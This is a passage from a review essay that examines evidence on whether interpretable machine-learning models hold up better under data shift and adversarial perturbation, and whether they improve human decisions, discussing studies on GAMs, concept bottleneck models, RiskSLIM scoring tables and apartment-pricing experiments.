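The most direct test of additive models is a 2026 study by Dimitriadis and colleagues. They took 48 regression datasets with purely numerical inputs from the TALENT collection and used an evolutionary search to find a region of each to hide from training. For each region the search proposed, they trained a simple model on the remaining rows and tested it on the hidden ones, and the search moved towards the regions where the predictions were worst. For most datasets the simple model was a nearest-neighbour method, which averages the outcomes of the most similar training rows. For the others it was a support vector machine, which fits a smoother function. The procedure produced usable splits for 40 datasets, and the researchers kept the hardest third of the range for each.

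They then compared their own GA2M with LightGBM. The curves in this GA2M are splines, which are straight or cubic pieces joined at fixed points. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to that of always predicting the mean. A perfect model scores 1, one only as accurate as predicting the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

On the 22 datasets in the final comparison, the GA2M's R² fell by an average of 0.247 less than LightGBM's. The researchers bootstrapped the 22 differences, resampling them 10,000 times, and obtained a p-value of 0.006 and a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.49. The table shows five of these datasets and one that the researchers left out of the comparison.

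| Dataset | GA2M, ordinary test | GA2M, hidden region | LightGBM, ordinary test | LightGBM, hidden region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | 0.995 | 0.904 | 0.992 | −0.275 |
| Concrete strength | 0.934 | 0.750 | 0.909 | 0.478 |
| Wind | 0.810 | 0.569 | 0.783 | 0.418 |
| Robot arm (kin8nm) | 0.611 | 0.119 | 0.824 | 0.474 |
| Temperature forecasts (Bias-correction) | 0.924 | 0.111 | 0.933 | 0.748 |
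| Computer activity (cpu-small), left out | 0.977 | −231.8 | 0.979 | −5.47 |

The GA2M lost less on 18 of the 22 datasets, which would happen only about 0.2% of the time if each model were equally likely to come out ahead, so the direction of the result is fairly secure. The size of the advantage is much less certain. Its median is about 0.12, half the mean, and the mean falls to about 0.10 without the two largest values. The largest, 2.12, comes from a dataset of laptop prices. Both models scored below zero on that dataset, according to the supplementary results, so the researchers should have excluded it under their own rule.

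That rule removes datasets on which neither model beat the mean. This is sensible for comparing models that work, but it leaves out the GA2M's worst failures, which a company deploying the model could not leave out. LightGBM did less badly on eight of the twelve datasets that the supplement lists under this rule. On two of them, the GA2M's R² fell to −111 and −232, while LightGBM's was about −5.5. An R² of −232 means a squared error 233 times as large as the error from guessing the mean. Including these two datasets would turn the GA2M's average advantage into a large disadvantage.

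Splines can fail this badly because their curves are unconstrained where there are no data, and pair terms multiply two curves, which amplifies any extreme values. Tree models mostly predict values learned from nearby training rows, so their errors tend to stay bounded. Dimitriadis and colleagues saw some curves and heat maps in their plots rise or fall steeply in regions without data.

The way the researchers chose the hidden regions may also have favoured the GA2M. Tree models and nearest-neighbour methods both predict from the outcomes of similar rows, so they may tend to predict poorly in the same regions. The GA2M's mean advantage was 0.31 on the 16 datasets split with the nearest-neighbour method, but only 0.07 on the six split with the support vector machine. Both of the GA2M's collapses were among those six. This difference is what one would expect if the choice of method mattered,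 but six datasets are too few to be sure.

LightGBM was also the only model used for comparison, and hidden regions were the only kind of change tested. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) compares tree-based models, neural networks and methods designed for robustness on a collection of classification tasks with real shifts, which is a more natural test. Dimitriadis and colleagues point out that TableShift did not examine how the structure of GAMs affects their behaviour under shift. Running EBMs and rule lists on the same tasks would be an obvious next step.

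Additive models are likely to fill some gaps in the data well. Suppose a clinic gives patients a risk score, and its records include young patients with low blood pressure (average score 1), old patients with low pressure (3) and old patients with high pressure (6), but no young patients with high pressure. An additive model learns that old age adds 2 and high pressure adds 3, so it predicts 4 for the missing group. A method that copies the score of the nearest group would predict 1 or 6. The additive model's prediction is right if high pressure adds 3 at every age, but too low if high pressure is especially dangerous in the young, and the clinic can't tell from its records which is true.

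Dimitriadis and colleagues make a general version of this argument. Data can cover every value of each input but still lack some combinations of those values. Their GA2M fits functions of only one or two inputs, so it has fewer gaps to fill than a model that fits all the inputs jointly. But probably no one could read their model, because it includes a term for every pair of inputs, which would mean 190 heat maps for 20 inputs.

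### Short formulas outside their data

Scientists often need to predict outside the range of their data, for example to find a material better than any they have made. Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning*, compared very simple models with black boxes on nine scientific datasets, including the melting points of compounds, the strength of concrete and the weight of fish. A program multiplied together two to five randomly chosen inputs, each raised to a power or replaced by its logarithm, and repeated this 500,000 times. It kept the product that correlated best with the outcome. A straight line on that one product was the whole model. For concrete, one such product was

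cement^(1/2) · days^(1/4) / (fine aggregate^(1/2) · water^(3/2))

The researchers compared the linear models with two black boxes, a random forest and a neural network, both with default settings and all the original inputs. When the test cases were a random sample, the typical error was 0.67 of the outcome's standard deviation for the linear models and 0.33 for the black boxes. When the researchers grouped similar cases into clusters and tested on whole clusters left out of training, the errors were 0.81 and 0.77. The linear models were more accurate in 13% of the random splits and about 40% of the cluster splits.

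The readable models nearly caught up, but mainly because the black boxes got so much worse. Errors of 0.77 and 0.81 are both poor, since always guessing the mean would give an error of about 1. The lines also had some advantage in the comparison, because the program chose each product using a separate set of cases from which the black boxes with the original inputs learned nothing. In the cluster tests, those cases came from yet another region of the data. The lines almost always beat the black boxes on two datasets, fish weight and the heat capacity of molecules, where a single product fitted the data unusually well.

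Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, report a stronger case. They trained graph neural networks, which compute how objects such as particles affect one another, in a way that favored passing only a few numbers between objects. They then used symbolic regression to search for short formulas that reproduce the parts of each network. The search recovered known force laws and, in a detailed simulation of dark matter, found a new formula that uses the masses of nearby structures to predict how concentrated the dark matter is. The formulas predicted data from outside the training distribution better than the networks they came from.

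Each formula was derived from a network and had no better data to learn from, so its advantage must come from its form. Short formulas suit physics, where many laws are short. There is no reason to think that a short law determines who will be arrested again. A short formula can also give wrong answers with no sign of uncertainty, like the one in the factory simulation that left out batch size.

A more general guarantee covers small changes, but they have to be very small. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove a theorem about what happens to a good model when the mix of cases changes but the outcome depends on the inputs as before. If the model's error is within ε/2 of the best in its class, it will still be within ε of the new best, provided that the change between the two distributions D and D′ satisfies

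KL(D‖D′) ≤ ε²/8

KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. With ε at four percentage points, the limit on KL is 0.0002. If age is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 years and nothing else changes, the guarantee covers a shift in average age of less than four months. Even within that limit, the best model may have become worse. The theorem also holds for any class of models, so it gives no reason to prefer readable ones.

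### Correlations that break

A model that relies on a spurious correlation fails when that correlation ends. Richens and Everitt proved that a model would need causal knowledge to cope with every such change. A more modest hope is that a model built around meaningful concepts will ignore some misleading cues.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this on photographs of birds. They pasted the birds onto new backgrounds so that the background predicted the species during training but not during testing. For example, every black-billed cuckoo might appear on a forest path in the training images and in a coffee shop in the test images. An ordinary network can learn to recognise the path instead of the bird. A concept bottleneck model, which has to identify the species from concepts such as wing colour, made fewer errors than an ordinary network when the backgrounds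 changed.

Koh and colleagues attribute the advantage to species sharing concepts. Only the cuckoo appears on forest paths, but many species have dark wings, and those species appear on many backgrounds. The background is therefore a poor guide to wing colour, so the network is more likely to rely on the wing itself. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and stress that the result depends on the set of concepts. If every concept belonged to a single species, the background would predict the concepts as well as it predicts the species.

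This explanation depends on the labels, not on whether anyone understands them. If the researchers had replaced names like "dark wing" with codes like "label 17" and kept no record of what the codes meant, the network would have trained on the same numbers and performed equally well with the coffee shop, but no one could have read it.

A later paper, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), used post hoc methods to find which parts of an input affected each predicted concept. It concluded that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input, so a network may predict "dark wing" without using the part of the image that shows the wing.

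Another problem is leakage, which occurs when the concept layer carries information other than the concepts. A bottleneck usually outputs numbers rather than yes-or-no answers, and small differences between the numbers can encode this extra information. Suppose the network outputs 0.90 for "dark wing" when the background is a beach and 0.91 when it is a forest. A reader would take both as "yes". But if the final stage gives this output a weight of 100, the difference shifts the log odds of a species by 1, so the background still affects the prediction. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes this criticism in its title, and *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites several papers on measuring or removing leakage. Leakage threatens both readability and the protection against spurious cues, since both require the final stage to use only the concepts.

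Interpretability did not protect models that predict re-arrest from losing accuracy in a new place. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020), which Rudin co-wrote, tested models trained on data from Broward County, Florida, in Kentucky, and vice versa. Within each place, the interpretable models predicted about as well as the black boxes, but both kinds got worse across places. In predicting convictions on any new charge within two years, the interpretable Florida models lost 4.6% to 12.0% of their AUC in Kentucky, while the black boxes lost 5.1% to 8.6%.

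The readable models do help to explain the failure. An algorithm called RiskSLIM produced a scoring table for each place, and both tables turn a score into a probability in the same way:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − score))

| Points | Broward County | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aged 31 or under | At least 2 prior arrests |
| 1 | At least 4 prior misdemeanour charges | At least 3 prior arrests |
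| 1 | Charged within the last three years | At least 5 prior arrests |

A man of 25 with one prior arrest, which led to a charge last year, scores 2 on the Florida table, for a probability of 50%, and 0 on the Kentucky table, for a probability of 12%. Wang and colleagues found that the risk peaks between the ages of 18 and 29 in Broward County but in the early to mid thirties in Kentucky, and is lower overall in Kentucky. AUC measures only how well a model ranks people, so a model whose probabilities are all too high could have the same AUC as before. The Florida models' probabilities may therefore have been less accurate in Kentucky than the loss of AUC suggests.

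A model's stability within one place did not indicate how it would do in another. RiskSLIM, trained on five overlapping parts of the Kentucky data, produced the same table four or five times on almost every problem. This shows that the table does not depend much on which people from Kentucky are in the sample. A move to Florida changes more than the sample, so a judge in Kentucky who took this consistency as a sign of a dependable model could be misled.

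This is better evidence that interpretable models let people check what changed than that they tend to hold up better when the data change. Anyone can compare the two tables and see that age matters in one place and prior arrests in the other. But Wang and colleagues' main advice is to train a separate model for each place and update it over time. That advice follows from the drop in AUC, which they could have measured without reading any model.

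### Small changes that an attacker chooses

The best evidence that interpretable models hold up better against adversarial changes comes from music. In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) attacked networks that rate the emotions in film music. The ordinary black box converts the frequencies in a ten-second clip directly into eight ratings, including tension and tenderness. The concept bottleneck model first predicts seven qualities that musicians recognise, such as melodiousness, dissonance and rhythmic complexity, then calculates each emotion rating as a weighted sum of them.

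The attack changes the numbers that describe a clip in up to 1,000 steps, each meant to increase the network's error, and never moves any number by more than 0.001. The researchers also used adversarial training, the standard defence, which adds attacked clips to the training data. They trained each network ten times.

| Network | Trained on concept labels | Trained on attacked clips | Correlation with true ratings, no attack | Effect of attack on error |
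|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | No | No | 0.73 | Large |
| Same layout as the bottleneck model | No | No | 0.70 | Large |
| Concept bottleneck model | Yes | No | 0.67 | Much smaller |
| Black box, adversarially trained | No | Yes | 0.67 | Much smaller |
| Same layout, adversarially trained | No | Yes | 0.66 | Much smaller |

The concept bottleneck model withstood the attack about as well as the adversarially trained networks. Its predictions also correlated about as well with the true ratings on normal clips, so both methods seem to have reduced accuracy by about the same amount. The bottleneck model did not need the extra computation of adversarial training, as Hoedt and colleagues point out, but it did need musicians to rate 5,000 clips.

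The network in the second row is a control with the same narrow layer of seven numbers but no concept labels. It was as fragile as the black box, so the narrow layer alone does not make a model robust. The concept labels probably do, but they also came with much more training data. Every network learned emotions from the same 360 clips, while the bottleneck model also learned from the 5,000 clips with concept ratings. A fairer comparison would be with a black box that also learns to predict the concept ratings but does not have to base its emotion ratings on them. If it were equally robust, the extra data would explain the result, and the readable final stage would add no robustness.

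The study covers only one task, and its test set contains about 36 clips. The added noise may also have been audible, since it was somewhat louder, relative to the music, than noise that listeners could moderately perceive in earlier work. Still, black boxes that gave wildly wrong ratings because of faint noise were clearly less robust than the bottleneck model.

Sparse models for tabular data look worse under attack. Hsu and colleagues prove that short rule lists are fragile if an attacker can flip a few yes-or-no inputs. If the first rule in a list predicts "no fraud" for every customer with an account older than ten years, an attacker who can change that one entry gets "no fraud" however suspicious the other entries are. Linear models are similarly weak because an attacker can push cases near the dividing line across it. The theorem does not show whether black boxes would do better, and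 Hsu and colleagues cite work that found wider, more complex networks more vulnerable.

Such a change also may not test robustness, which concerns small, irrelevant changes. Changing one pixel in a photograph doesn't matter, but changing one input to a three-input model usually does, because each input affects its prediction. When the age of the account changes, the rule list still applies its rules correctly, and the fault lies in letting customers edit that entry. A published scoring table does make an attack easier, because it lists exactly which entries to change. An attacker can also find a black box's weak points, but has to search for them.

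### Robust training and readable gradients

Robustness and interpretability also seem to be linked in the opposite direction, since training a network to resist attacks can make its explanations easier to read. The reason is that attacks and many explanations use the same quantity. The gradient of a network's error, written ∂L/∂xⱼ for input j, shows how fast the error L grows as that input increases. If an attacker can change every input by a small amount ε, the most that the error can rise is approximately

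ε · (|∂L/∂x₁| + |∂L/∂x₂| + … + |∂L/∂xₙ|)

For a colour image with 150,528 numbers, the sum can be large even if every term is tiny. With an average gradient of 0.001, changing each number by 0.01 raises the error by about 1.5, which is enough to turn a confident correct answer into a wrong one. A saliency map, a common post hoc explanation, shows these gradients, or those of the network's output, as a heat map. An ordinary network's map often looks like noise because thousands of irrelevant pixels each have a little influence.

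Adversarial training makes the sum smaller. Responding slightly to every pixel now works less well than relying on the pixels that distinguish the objects, so the network's saliency map starts to show their outlines. Hoedt and colleagues cite a study that found the saliency maps of robust models easier to comprehend, and others in which training a network to have interpretable gradients made it more robust. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that simply penalises large gradients and improves both robustness and the coherence of the maps.

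These results show that readable maps and robustness can have a common cause, but not that readable maps make a network robust. Chen and colleagues' experiments help to distinguish between these possibilities. Their method combines adversarial training with explanation guidance, which penalises the network when its saliency map differs from a guide image. They also tested the method with each part removed in turn. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that each version classified correctly. The first four rows cover collections of everyday photographs or wildlife pictures from one camera site, and the last three cover pictures from other camera sites.

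| Images | Ordinary training | Guidance without adversarial training | Adversarial training without guidance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabelMe | 4.2 | 11.3 | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| SUN09 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 55.2 | 52.2 |
| VOC2007 | 13.0 | 17.2 | 47.6 | 45.2 |
| Location 38 | 9.8 | 36.2 | 54.3 | 54.5 |
| Location 43 | 16.4 | 18.9 | 49.6 | 48.3 |
| Location 46 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 42.8 | 42.4 |
| Location 100 | 12.1 | 26.6 | 62.4 | 55.3 |

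Adversarial training provides nearly all the robustness. Guidance alone helps noticeably at two of the camera sites and hardly at all at most of the others. When added to adversarial training, it more often lowers robustness a little than raises it. If clearer explanations made networks robust, guidance should have helped much more. The guide was crude, though, usually just a greyscale copy of the image.

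A saliency map can also be stable but wrong. Chen and colleagues warn that a network's map may stay the same under attack yet highlight a misleading region, such as the background behind a dog. They also cite an attack that drastically distorts the map without changing the prediction. So a user who checks a robust prediction against its explanation may be relying on an explanation that is less robust than the prediction.

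### Smoothness, better inputs and extra labels

If something other than readability produces these benefits, a black box that has it should show them too. A few experiments come close to testing this.

Dimitriadis and colleagues attribute their result to the smoothness of splines. LightGBM adds up decision trees, so its predictions move in steps, and a step in the wrong place can spoil every prediction in a gap. But they did not test a smooth black box, such as a neural network, which would have shown whether smoothness is enough without additive structure. They also did not vary smoothness within their own model. Their method can penalize bends in a curve, but they fixed the penalty's weight at zero, so the smoothness came only from the shape of the splines. Rerunning the model with several weights would take little compute and would show whether smoother curves fill gaps better and whether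 they prevent the two collapses.

Muckley and colleagues also added the best product of inputs, which had helped the readable models, to the data for the random forest and the neural network. In most cases, these black boxes' predictions on new clusters improved or stayed the same. On four of the nine datasets, the straight lines did about as well on new clusters as the best black box of any kind. A scientist who has found a good formula can therefore use it in either type of model. Scientists can also read the formula, so readability may still help them find good inputs, even if the final model does not need to be readable.

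The clearest evidence that extra labels help comes from one of Chen and colleagues' follow-up tests, which replaced the greyscale guides with guides that people had drawn and kept the rest of the method the same. On photographs from collections that the network had not trained on, accuracy rose from 38.2% to 40.2% on LabelMe, from 39.0% to 45.4% on SUN09 and from 46.6% to 56.8% on VOC2007. The network was still a black box. It did better because people had marked where to look in the images, much as people had labelled the features of birds for Koh and colleagues' model.

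Hsu and colleagues suggest another source of robustness, which is to keep several good models in reserve. When an attack succeeds against one member of a Rashomon set, its owner can switch to another. This works only if the models disagree, because on the attacked cases

|error of the new model − error of the old model| ≤ share of cases on which they disagree

If the old model is wrong on 60% of attacked cases and the new one disagrees with it on 5%, the new one is still wrong on at least 55%. If they disagree on 40%, the new model's error could fall to 20%. In experiments with sparse decision trees, the trees that differed most from the attacked one did best. But each extra tree an organisation reveals reduces privacy by helping outsiders reconstruct the training data, and varied trees help them most.

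Sparse trees suit this scheme because an algorithm can list every good one, which is impossible for large networks. But when Hsu and colleagues repeated the experiment with small neural networks, they found the same trade-off between robustness and privacy. People can switch models without knowing how the attack works or reading either model.

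## Do people make better decisions with interpretable models?

Researchers can measure a model's accuracy and robustness without anyone reading the model, but its usefulness depends on the people who receive its predictions. In medicine, lending and government, a person often makes the final decision. Seeing how the model works could help that person predict its output more accurately, follow it more often when it is right, overrule it more often when it is wrong, or make better decisions overall.

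A person can gain in one of these ways and lose in another. For a yes-or-no decision, the person's accuracy is

p · a + (1 − p) · r

where p is the share of cases the model gets right, a is the share of those cases in which the person agrees with it, and r is the share of its mistakes that the person overrules. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and its users accept 85% of its correct advice and overrule 60% of its mistakes. They decide correctly in 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 60% = 80% of cases. Now suppose an explanation makes them more trusting, so that a rises to 95% and r falls to 40%. Their accuracy rises to 84%, even though they catch fewer mistakes. With a model that is right only 60% of the time, the same explanation would lower their accuracy from 75% to 73%.

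### Pricing apartments

The most thorough test of these gains is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help.

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 Americans online and randomly assigned them to five groups. Four groups used a linear model with either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. The fifth group had no model. The "black box" was therefore a simple model with its workings hidden. The two-input and eight-input models gave the same rounded prediction for every apartment but one, so differences between the four groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model. This design holds accuracy fixed, as the production reading of usefulness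 requires.

Participants practised on ten apartments in New York and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model overprices such apartments because it adds $350,000 per bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. In a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, the two extra bathrooms add $700,000.

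People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were clearly better at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who used the eight-input black box, although following it more closely would have helped them. People with a model priced ordinary apartments better than people without one, but worse than the model alone. People said they were more confident in the clear two-input model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not act on this confidence, and the difference disappeared in the second experiment.

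Surprisingly, people who saw the model's coefficients corrected its inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment less than people who did not (p = 0.003). For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the coefficients gave estimates further from the true price, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's prediction. People with any model did worse on this apartment than people with none.

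| Experiment | People | What changed | Did people follow the clear two-input model more closely? | Did visible coefficients affect correction of the three-bathroom apartment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | No | People corrected it less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | No | People corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People first gave their own estimates | No | No significant difference |
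| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about odd layouts | Not a question in this experiment | Less without the warning, no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. The first is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who knew the coefficients had correctly guessed that the prediction would be high. The others had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would account for the odd layout. The second explanation is information overload. People who are busy with coefficients may not notice that an apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom.

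The fourth experiment was designed to distinguish between anchoring and information overload. It removed the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, since that guess could have acted as an anchor. People who saw the coefficients still corrected the price less than those who didn't. When a red message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, the two groups corrected the price by similar amounts. Anchoring therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The result fits information overload, but the model had only two inputs, so there was little information to process. Perhaps seeing how the price was calculated made it look justified, and the warning counteracted that. The experiment does not distinguish between these two possibilities.

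The evidence for the overload account is stronger for ordinary apartments. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients did worst at guessing the model's predictions, following it and pricing the apartments. This comparison was not among the registered hypotheses, but the result was the same in both experiments.

All four experiments used lay people, one kind of task and one linear model. Participants received a fixed payment, so nobody earned more for being careful. An estate agent with money at stake might have noticed the bathrooms. Still, a two-input linear model is about as easy to understand as a model can be, and seeing how it worked did not improve people's decisions.

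### Understanding models in public policy

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested whether people understand interpretable models better. They ran two studies, each with 168 people. In one, people who worked in school education saw models that predict whether a student will fail. In the other, people who worked in real estate saw models that predict whether a house will sell for at least $645,000, which could help a tax office choose houses to inspect.

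Each person used a random forest and one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression. Some saw the random forest with post hoc explanations from SHAP. For each model, participants had to predict its output for one case and name the input that mattered most to the model overall.

Neither study found a significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes on either task. However, people rated the interpretable models as more confusing (p = 0.004 in education and below 0.001 in housing). Bell and colleagues later write that the two kinds of model did not differ on any of their four measures, which contradicts their own results on confusion.

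A decision tree's layout shows the order in which the model tests its inputs, and readers can mistake that order for importance. In the housing study, 71 of the 84 people who saw the linear formula named the house's grade as the most important input, while the answers of people who saw the tree were split mainly among three inputs. Many of those who saw the tree picked whatever was at the top or bottom of the diagram, although the instructions had explained which inputs mattered most.

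The studies are weaker evidence in favour of black boxes than they seem. All participants, even those with a black box, saw a list of the inputs with the important ones in darker colours, so the answer to the second question was already on their screens. The first question was also a coarse measure of understanding, because participants made only one yes-or-no prediction per model. This may be why the result differs from that of the apartment experiments, where people guessed a dozen prices and the clear two-input model had a large advantage.

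Nobody in these studies had to decide whether to tutor a student or inspect a house. The apartment experiments showed that people can predict a model's output without knowing when to overrule it.

### Direct comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Two newer experiments compared the decisions people made with readable models and with unreadable support. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time, with bonuses of up to £5 for accuracy. Everyone had a GAM to help them, but only half saw its curves. The researchers also varied how much people could change the model's predictions. The table shows the average error in bicycles. The model's own error was about 80.

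| What people could do with the model's prediction | Curves shown | Curves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Use it unchanged or do without the model | 121.6 | 137.0 |
| Change it by up to 50 or do without the model | 105.8 | 113.4 |
| Change it freely | 96.6 | 102.7 |

People who saw the curves had smaller errors in every row, by 6% overall, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). They were only slightly more likely to choose the model (64% against 60%). Bohlen and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting such a small effect would take at least 1,300 or so people, so the experiment does not rule out a modest benefit. One of them, Mathias Kraus, helped create the type of GAM they used, so they had no obvious reason to want a weak result.

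Letting people adjust the predictions had a much clearer effect. The average error was 128 for people who could not change them and 100 for people who could change them freely. This is partly because people who chose not to use the model never saw its predictions, while everyone who could change them freely did. A company could get this benefit from a black box model by letting people correct its predictions.

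The curves were also a weak form of help, because people saw them only once, before making any predictions. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) gave people information about every case. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in another, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart. A concept bottleneck model supplied a prediction based on six concepts, such as "time pressure" in an email or a striped chest on a bird. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right on 80% of them. The table gives the percentage of cases that people classified correctly.

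| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Prediction only | 81 | 79 |
| Prediction and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Prediction and concepts that people could change | 83 | 83 |

People who saw the model's concepts as well as its prediction were two to four points more accurate than people who saw only the prediction, but none of these differences was significant. On emails that the model misclassified, however, people who saw its concepts but could not change them were right 68% of the time, against 55% for people who saw only its prediction (p = 0.047). The apartment experiments found no such gain. It did not appear for sparrows either, where the significant gains over having no support came on birds that the model classified correctly.

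Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts can help more than an unexplained prediction if people work with them actively. People who changed at least one concept classified 86% of sparrows correctly, significantly more than the 79% for people who saw only predictions (p = 0.049). But this comparison leaves out the 30 of 86 people who never changed a concept, who may have been less careful in general. Bogani and colleagues reply that leaving out such people made no difference in the email study. This supports their conclusion, but careful inspection may matter more for sparrows than for emails. A better test would require everyone in both groups to spend the same effort on each bird.

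An earlier experiment on concepts, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), was too small to settle whether they improve people's decisions. Bogani and colleagues note that its study of laypeople, based on the card game blackjack, had 13 people per group, and that its study of skin specialists had no group that saw only the model's predictions.

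### What experiments on explanations add

Far more experiments have tested explanations of black boxes than have tested interpretable models. The experiments on explanations are indirect evidence about interpretable models, since an explanation may fail to help people because it misrepresents the black box.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Whether people saw an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

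A comparison across experiments can miss a real effect, because experiments with explanations may also differ from the others in their tasks and participants. The analysis also grouped all explanations together, so it cannot distinguish the effect of a short rule list from that of a heat map. Still, a large, general benefit from explanations would probably have shown up, so the analysis suggests there isn't one.

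Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination was better than either (g = 0.46), and when the AI outperformed people, the combination was worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. People identified 81% of birds correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If so, a readable model won't help much when its reader knows too little about the task to recognise bad reasoning.

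In October 2026 the same researchers published an update covering only generative AI, such as chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, analyzed 1,955 results from 420 papers and found that AI improved people's performance more when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This does not clearly reverse their earlier finding on explanations, because the update excludes simple predictive models and a chatbot's explanation is more text from the same black box. The analysis of explanations was also exploratory, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such associations may reflect other features of the experiments.

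The clearest experiment on catching mistakes is in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). In it, 457 hospital clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They were right 73.0% of the time without AI. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without an explanation and by 4.4 with one.

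The researchers also showed clinicians predictions from models they had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one such model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps of the chest X-ray, which for the biased models highlighted irrelevant areas, such as those with low bone density. The biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without an explanation and by 9.1 points with one. The difference was not significant, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Explanations may have reduced the harm somewhat, but they clearly did not undo it.

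With a heat map, the reader has to infer from highlighted bones that the model is using age. A rule list would include the rule "if aged 80 or over, predict pneumonia", and most doctors would probably object to it. An experiment that showed clinicians the same bias as a written rule would test interpretable models much more directly.

Other studies show why it's important to measure separately how often people catch an AI's mistakes. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with over 1,500 people in which explanations made them more likely to accept an AI's decisions, even when those decisions were wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit from explanations, but tested only cases in which the advice was correct. In such a study, an explanation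 that makes people agree with everything looks as good as one that improves their judgement. If the invented example at the start of this section included only correct advice, the more trusting users would appear to improve from 85% to 95%.

Some experiments report better decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment on detecting deceptive text and found that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's accuracy. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues in which transparency made experts more likely both to follow accurate recommendations and to reject inaccurate ones. Not every study of experts has found such a benefit, though. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. An AI's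 predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heat maps brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

### Scores that people work out by hand

Interpretable models can be useful even when they are no more accurate than other models and do not help people spot wrong predictions. For example, a nurse can add up a simple score at a bedside, and a field worker can remember one, but neither could do the same with a large neural network.

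The apartment experiments give some support for this use. People who saw the two-input model could work out its predictions much better than the other groups could. In a pilot for the third experiment, their estimates for new apartments were closer to the model's even before they saw its prediction, probably because they had learned how much a bathroom and a square foot were worth. This should have improved their own estimates for ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than people. People found it hard to work out the eight-input model's predictions even with its coefficients on the screen, which suggests that a score meant for mental arithmetic must have very few inputs.

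*Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) turns black-box models for heart transplantation into nomograms, printed charts that let a doctor read off a risk with a ruler. Testing a chart on later patients can show whether its predictions stay accurate, but finding out whether doctors treat patients better with it would require comparing their decisions with those of doctors who have the original software or no model.

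### Reasons for refusing a loan

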